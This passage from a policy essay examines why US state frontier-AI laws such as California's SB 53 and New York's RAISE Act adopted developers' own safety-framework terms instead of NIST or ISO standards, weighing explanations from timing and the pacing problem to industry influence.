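New York dropped the part of its bill that did not depend on the company's own document, as California had after the veto. New York kept the faster deadline, perhaps because it did not affect decisions about releasing models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026.

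The new office may eventually matter more than the wording, because its officials can compare several companies' frameworks and ask why one threshold is looser than another, even if they cannot order a change. California divides the work between its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and the attorney general.

Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, adds the annual independent audits that California had taken out. These audits may face the problems that commenters on the draft California Report had warned about: few qualified evaluators, no agreed evaluation standards, and obstacles to getting access to the models. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but needs something other than the company's own framework to judge whether those were the right tests.

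Laws of this kind are still rare. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related state bills that year. Only a dozen, in nine states, were about the safety of the most advanced models, compared with 320 about deepfakes. With so few examples, a legislator in a third or fourth state will tend to start from California's text. Companies prefer this because they can then publish one document for several states.

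### When company documents change and the law does not

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. On 24 February, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which now relies on documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

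The 2023 policy had allowed an exception only for extreme emergencies. The new condition covers ordinary competition, much like the "white knight clause" that Campos had criticised. Legislators had spent two years modelling duties on policies best known for developers' readiness to pause. SB 53 does not require a framework to include a pause, so it did not prevent the change.

Whether the law applied to the change depends on which document counts as the framework. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic presented a framework written for the California law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. A company that keeps one document for the state and another for its voluntary commitments can put firm promises in the second, where the attorney general cannot enforce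 them, and drop them without justifying the change under the law.

Anthropic had argued in July 2025 that a transparency law would stop companies withdrawing their disclosures. The law does that, because Anthropic still has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and the public could compare its new policy with the old one. But the company can still withdraw the commitments it made in the policy.

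SB 53 is hard to update. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who has to comply, and only the legislature can change them. No agency is responsible for revising the ten subjects. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September.

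Companies could move away from capability thresholds while the law continues to require them. For instance, once a model has passed most of its developer's thresholds, they no longer help the developer make decisions, and a fuller risk estimate or a safety case would be more useful. Under SB 53, the company would still have to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds. It might keep using thresholds as a minimum beneath its other methods, or it might write a paragraph about them that nobody inside the company uses. The European code has the same problem to a greater degree because it makes capability tiers compulsory, though its drafters asked for regular reviews.

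California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as meeting the state's incident-reporting requirements if it is at least as strict. A federal text that uses different terms could therefore take the place of that part of the law without a vote by the state legislature.

### Audits, internal controls and safety cases

Anthropic supported the state laws but has since argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that because AI is advancing so fast, transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and governments need a larger role.

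Several texts from 2026 go beyond transparency and use terms for verifying claims, as Illinois does with audits. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 concerns the enrolment of AI auditors with the state. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Under such a scheme, the certifying organisations would have to decide what counts as safe enough, and their criteria could become another source of terms alongside the companies and the standards bodies.

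The White House used similar language on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

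These terms resemble those of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the American law on corporate accounting, and come from neither company safety policies nor NIST. Under that act, managers report on their internal controls, an outside auditor examines those controls, and an audit committee of the board oversees the auditor. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that somebody else wrote, but an auditor under the accord or Illinois's law will have to work mostly from the company's own promises unless a standards body or regulator supplies firmer criteria. If audits spread, demand for such standards will probably rise, since auditors are reluctant to sign an opinion without agreed criteria.

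That same month, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run. Reuters had reported on 9 September, in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, that the company wanted binding national regulation. The safety case proposal goes further than the California Report, which asked only to see any safety cases that companies already had, and further than any of the state laws, which leave the decision to train a model entirely to its developer.

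Requiring a safety case before training also revives the Chamber of Commerce's objection to SB 1047, that nobody can test a model before training it. A safety case at that stage has to rest on forecasts from smaller models, the security of the systems that will hold the weights, the restrictions on what the model can reach while it trains, and the points during training at which staff will test it and may stop. Those tests would be dangerous-capability evaluations, and the developer would still need a threshold for stopping. Company thresholds would then become part of the evidence in a safety case that someone else judges, provided that a government appoints a person with the power to reject it.

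## Which explanations fit the record

While California and New York were writing laws for frontier models, Colorado and Texas passed AI laws that name the NIST framework, and Montana passed one that directs companies to consider outside standards. Legislators in all five states had access to the same standards, so an explanation of the frontier laws' vocabulary also has to account for why the other three states' laws refer to them.

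### Colorado, Texas and Montana

The Colorado General Assembly acted first, with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Legislators wanted to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. From February 2026, most companies using such a system would have had to run a risk management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the company's size, the system's intended uses and the sensitivity of the data.

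A company sued by the attorney general also had a defence if it could show that it had found and fixed the violation itself, for example through user feedback or adversarial testing, and that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent. Compliance with the NIST framework would have been hard to prove, because the framework leaves so much open. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to prove, since a company can show an auditor's certificate.

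The act mostly did not regulate chatbots. A program that answered questions in ordinary language did not count as high-risk if its usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless it contributed to one of the listed decisions. The bill as introduced had duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting a model's capabilities and limitations, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The act therefore would not have covered a case in which a chatbot helped a novice with a pathogen.

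Texas and Montana followed. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's comparison of state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that Texas gives developers and deployers a defence if they comply with the NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework. Montana requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account.

| Law | Who has to act | Standards in the text | What they do |
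|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Mainly companies that use AI for important decisions about people | NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Help to judge a compulsory risk programme; form part of a defence |
| Texas, 2025 | Developers and deployers | NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework | Provide a defence |
| Montana | Companies that use AI in critical infrastructure | Outside standards | Company must consider them |
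| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | National and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, none named | Company describes how it approaches incorporating them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Outside standards, none named | Company describes how it "handles" incorporating them |

Colorado soon abandoned its approach. The governor set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Meanwhile, xAI challenged the 2024 act in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement about two months before the act's postponed start date, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case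 delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or ISO, and it drops the compulsory risk programme and the defence. It keeps the standards bodies' idea of intended use, since developers must still tell their customers what a system is for, which uses are harmful and what its limitations are. People denied a job or a loan can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider.

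Supporters defended the new law by pointing to the burden on companies. One sponsor called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with", according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of the risk programmes and other safety requirements. Neither statement explains why legislators removed the references to NIST and ISO. They may have done so only because they were removing the duties that the references supported.

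Fryc also compared pending bills and found that those on frontier models avoid naming NIST or ISO and use general phrases such as "industry-consensus best practices". Some go further than California by requiring companies to implement such standards, not just describe their approach. However, California's SB 1047 named both NIST and the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, so the state's drafters were once willing to name a standards body in a frontier bill.

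### What officials said about their choices

Few officials explained their choice of words. The clearest explanation on record comes from the California Assembly's privacy committee, which justified adding capability thresholds to SB 53 on the grounds that developers already used them and outsiders could check models against them. Senator Scott Wiener and the drafters of the European code explained only smaller choices, such as SB 1047's open-ended list of guidance and the code's preference for "risk modelling".

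These statements support parts of several explanations. The rest of the evidence is circumstantial: the order of events, similar wording in different texts, and people who worked on more than one of those texts. The table lists what each explanation assumes and what the record should show if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | Premises | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Standards bodies had too little ready when drafting began | Standards appear in laws once they exist |
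| No frontier-specific standards | General standards existed, but none explained how to deal with dangerous capabilities | Laws name standards for ordinary uses of AI, but not for frontier models |
| Pacing problem | AI changes faster than statutes, and legislators know it | Laws leave the details to documents that somebody can update quickly |
| First-mover drafting | Legislators start from existing texts on the same subject | Later bills repeat the terms of the first successful text in their field |
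| Summit diplomacy | Governments agreed on wording that companies would accept, and legislators borrowed it | Laws resemble the summit texts |
| Industry influence | Companies prefer their own terms and have the means to get them adopted | Laws match company proposals, and provisions that companies oppose disappear |

### Timing and the lack of frontier-specific standards

Timing alone explains the terms used in 2023 fairly well. But the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 were both available when legislators debated SB 1047 in 2024, and Colorado's legislature used both that May. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, NIST had also finished its Generative AI Profile. If legislators had only been waiting for standards to exist, SB 53 should have relied on them more than SB 1047 did, but it relied on them less.

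The lack of standards specific to frontier AI explains more. Colorado's and Montana's laws cover settings in which an organisation can name a system's purpose and the people it affects. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 suit those settings, but a developer of a general-purpose model would have found little in them about what to do if the model could help someone make a bioweapon.

California's conduct fits this account. Baker McKenzie notes that in September 2023, the month Anthropic published its first scaling policy, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop guidelines for buying and using generative AI based on the NIST framework. The state's guidelines draw heavily on it. Newsom, who later signed SB 53, was therefore familiar with NIST's approach and used it where the state was a customer and a purchasing officer could describe what a chatbot was for and who would use it.

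Texas fits this explanation less well, because its defence is available to developers as well as to companies that use AI in a particular setting. A legislature can evidently offer the general NIST framework to a broad group of companies. But legislators can accept gaps in a framework when following it is a defence rather than a duty, because other rules still apply. If they make the framework the main safeguard against a catastrophe, the law will have the same gaps.

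The lack of a frontier standard explains why California named none in SB 53, but it also cannot explain why the law contains capability thresholds, the companies' main measure. The drafters could have drawn on the general terms of risk management, as the European drafters partly did.

Federal politics may also have made drafters reluctant to name a particular body. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CSIS notes, and told NIST to revise its framework. A general phrase such as "national standards" would still apply after both changes. This is a guess, since the committee analyses of SB 53 discuss the new clause but don't mention the renaming.

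### The pacing problem

The idea that law lags behind technology is much older than generative AI. David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

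The American law professor Gary Marchant later examined the same difficulty in legal institutions, which he thought were changing too slowly to keep up with emerging technologies. He also argued that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and money to regulate these technologies comprehensively. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this as one reason regulators turn to experts in the industry they oversee. On this view, legislators left the details of frontier AI to the companies because only the companies could keep them up to date.

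Some of the record supports the explanation that standards adapt too slowly for frontier AI. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked for rules that keep pace with the technology, and under SB 53 a company can rewrite its framework at any time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects traditional regulation and standard-setting to adapt too slowly. He estimates that an AI capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. If that rate held through the five years between ISO's reviews of a standard, the cost would fall by a factor of 100,000. A standard written for a few rich laboratories could by then apply to thousands of firms.

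But a legislature can also keep pace by referring to a standard that someone else updates. Colorado's 2024 law referred to "the latest version" of the NIST framework, so a new version would have changed what companies had to consider without another vote. The pacing problem therefore explains why legislators left details to others, but not why they chose companies.

Colorado's method of referring to the latest version of NIST's framework had two weaknesses. It helps only if new versions appear, and in 2026 the first version was still current, more than three years after publication. It also gives whoever revises the framework power over the law. Colorado had intended to use the framework to judge whether companies were preventing discrimination, so the White House's 2025 instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from it could have weakened the state law without any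 action by Congress.

A law that relies on company frameworks has the same weakness, except that it gives the power to the company it regulates. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy was fast, as supporters of the pacing argument want, but it removed a commitment to pause.

Writers who accept that law lags behind AI also disagree about the remedy. Dickinson wants legislators to rely mainly on general law, such as liability for injuries, because early rules aimed at one technology may lock in immature designs and protect established firms. Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

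*From Principles to Rules* recommends that legislators start with broad principles, have regulators and outside parties supervise companies closely, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Schuett and his co-authors base this advice on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives differ from the public interest. SB 53 fits the first assumption but does much less about the second, because it doesn't require any agency to judge whether a company's framework is good enough.

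SB 53 is also less flexible than the pacing argument implies, since only the legislature can change its computing threshold or its requirement to describe capability thresholds. Ball points out that several computing thresholds were out of date when "reasoning" models arrived, because developers improved these models through further training after the main training run. Legislators who worried mainly about keeping up would probably have let an agency revise SB 53's computing threshold and its description requirement.

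### First-mover drafting

Drafting a bill on an unfamiliar subject is hard, so legislators who find a usable text often start from it. Fryc's comparison shows this happening in several areas of AI law.

| Subject | Text that later bills follow | Examples of later bills |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | California's SB 53 | Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799; Utah HB 286 |
| Liability for harm | Texas's defence | Maryland HB 712; Vermont H 792 |
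| Automated decisions about people | Colorado's 2024 act | Washington HB 2157; New York S 1169 |

Washington's bill presumes that a company complies if it follows the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's would require a risk management policy that conforms to the NIST framework or another standard the attorney general chooses. Standards vocabulary thus spread among bills on automated decisions much as developers' terms spread among frontier bills. Legislators seem to have followed the first text on their subject, whoever supplied its vocabulary.

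The same habit explains why some choices last after the original reasons for them are gone. Colorado repealed its NIST clause, but bills elsewhere had already adopted it. In frontier AI law, the figure of 10^26 operations moved from a research paper to Biden's executive order and then to state laws, and it stayed in use after the order was revoked.

First-mover drafting explains less about how the first text got its terms. SB 1047 came before SB 53, yet legislators dropped "hazardous capability" and "covered guidance" from SB 1047 during 2024, so something other than coming first decided which terms survived. The thresholds in SB 53 had an advantage because a committee could use company documents to show that several large firms already used them.

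### Summit diplomacy

The summits produced a kind of document that legislators could recognise. California and New York require much the same document that companies had promised at the Seoul summit. In Europe, the AI Act's instruction to consider international approaches provided a formal basis for using the Seoul text in the code of practice.

Independent researchers also adopted the summit vocabulary. *From Principles to Rules* compares regulatory approaches using the nine safety practices that the British government listed before Bletchley, the first of which was responsible capability scaling. Officials had assembled that list in a few weeks, largely from promises made by the companies to be regulated.

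However, diplomacy did not produce the thresholds in SB 53. The committee that added them cited company documents. SB 1047, which would have required testing and a written protocol, was introduced three months before the Seoul summit.

The international summits also moved towards investment and adoption. CSIS notes that the organisers of the 2025 meeting in Paris called it the AI Action Summit, and that India called the next one the AI Impact Summit. California, New York and Illinois still passed frontier laws built around safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026, so by then the vocabulary no longer depended on diplomatic support.

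CSIS offers an explanation it calls "coevolution", based on the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European code. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was a vice-chair for another part of the European code. State legislators coordinated their bills. Some of the civil society groups involved in both places received money from the same philanthropies, and nearly the same few companies commented on every text.

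Such a network could spread a vocabulary without a summit or a plan. But knowing a term does not make anyone choose it. American laws might have been different if the network had included more standards specialists, such as Marta Ziosi in Europe.

### Industry influence

Dickinson argues that companies often shape the laws meant to restrain them, because each company has a great deal at stake while the public's interest is spread thinly. Researchers call the extreme case regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in 2024, the experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. One way to set the agenda is to supply the vocabulary of the debate.

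In 2025, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, accused AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they meant replacing established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives. They argue that AI developers now decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision public authorities make in nuclear power, and have set a lower safety threshold than there would otherwise have been.

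Frontier AI laws give this criticism some support, because SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. The law sets a lower bar than company policies do for what counts as a catastrophe, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

The history of the bills also shows companies getting their way. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones, modelled on industry practice, became law. An early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in much the same way.

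*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one route of influence, the comments that people send to federal agencies. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related federal proposals and requests for information, and extracted the evidence each comment cited. Allowing for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that companies dominate regulators through comments alone.

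Comments to federal agencies are only weak evidence about the frontier laws, because state legislators wrote those laws and the comments do not record private meetings or testimony in Sacramento. The Californian committee also took its evidence on thresholds from companies' published policies, which a study of federal comments would miss.

Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences even if that group has not captured the regulator. They also cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. If so, standards do not necessarily protect against industry influence. A law built on NIST's framework might have pleased the companies too, since the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

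Several facts count against a simple story of capture:

- Researchers outside the companies helped to coin the main terms.
- Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even after legislators had removed the terms that critics called unclear.
- Illinois kept compulsory annual audits in its 2026 law, although companies had resisted them elsewhere.
- Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law lacked security measures, according to CSIS, yet SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights.

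People outside the companies helped coin the terms, but that is a weaker answer to Khlaaf and Myers West than it first appears, because they criticise safety organisations as well as the companies. Nor does it show that engineers from aviation or nuclear power had a fair hearing.

The dispute over SB 1047 suggests that companies cared more about duties than wording. Colorado's 2024 act supports the same reading, since it used NIST's and ISO's vocabulary and xAI still went to court to stop it. Industry influence therefore explains why the frontier laws impose light duties better than it explains their terms. But once a law holds a company to its own framework, the company's wording determines much of what the law requires, so a legislator who accepts the vocabulary for convenience may also be accepting a lighter duty.

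### If NIST had finished its frontier guidance in 2023

NIST first published its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, as a draft in July 2024. Any account of what would have happened if a final version had been available by the end of 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, is speculative, but some of the consequences are easier to judge than others.

NIST took 18 months to draft its general framework. At that speed, it would have had to begin the frontier guidance in mid-2022, before ChatGPT and almost a year before Shevlane and colleagues described dangerous-capability evaluations. Its staff would have had to either write something general, which legislators would have found as hard to use as the existing framework, or consult the same small group of researchers and companies that produced the developers' terms. The actual drafts include capability tests, so the official guidance probably would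 have too.

A finished guidance document would have changed SB 1047's early history more than its central idea. Wiener could have pointed to it when trade associations objected that nobody knew what "covered guidance" would include. He might still have had to retreat, because an official document with demanding requirements would have given companies something more specific to oppose.

SB 53 might then have named NIST and required companies to describe the likely attackers, estimate the chance and severity of harm, and compare the result with a stated tolerance. That would have answered part of Campos's criticism. Companies would still have chosen the tolerance, because the drafts leave it to them. A committee that wanted something outsiders could check would still have had reason to ask for thresholds.

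Political changes could also have affected a law that named a standard. The Trump administration could have withdrawn or rewritten guidance that NIST had issued under Biden. A state law that referred to the latest version would have changed with it, while one that referred to the 2023 version would have stayed the same but become outdated. Legislators can also remove the reference themselves, as Colorado's did before anybody had used it.

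The effect in Europe would probably have been small. American guidance could not have replaced a harmonised standard, though the code's drafters might have cited NIST more often.

The greatest difference might have been in court. Fryc explains that judges often treat industry standards as evidence of what a reasonable company would do, even when no statute requires them. He predicts that judges will treat NIST's framework the same way, but the cases he cites on this point all predate it. Such evidence would also have limits, since in some of those cases following industry standards did not protect manufacturers that had resisted safer designs or failed to warn of a known risk.

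If NIST had finalized its guidance, someone injured by a person using a frontier model could have cited it to argue that the developer had been careless. Without it, a court is more likely to compare the developer with its competitors, and most of the available evidence about their practices comes from their own frameworks.
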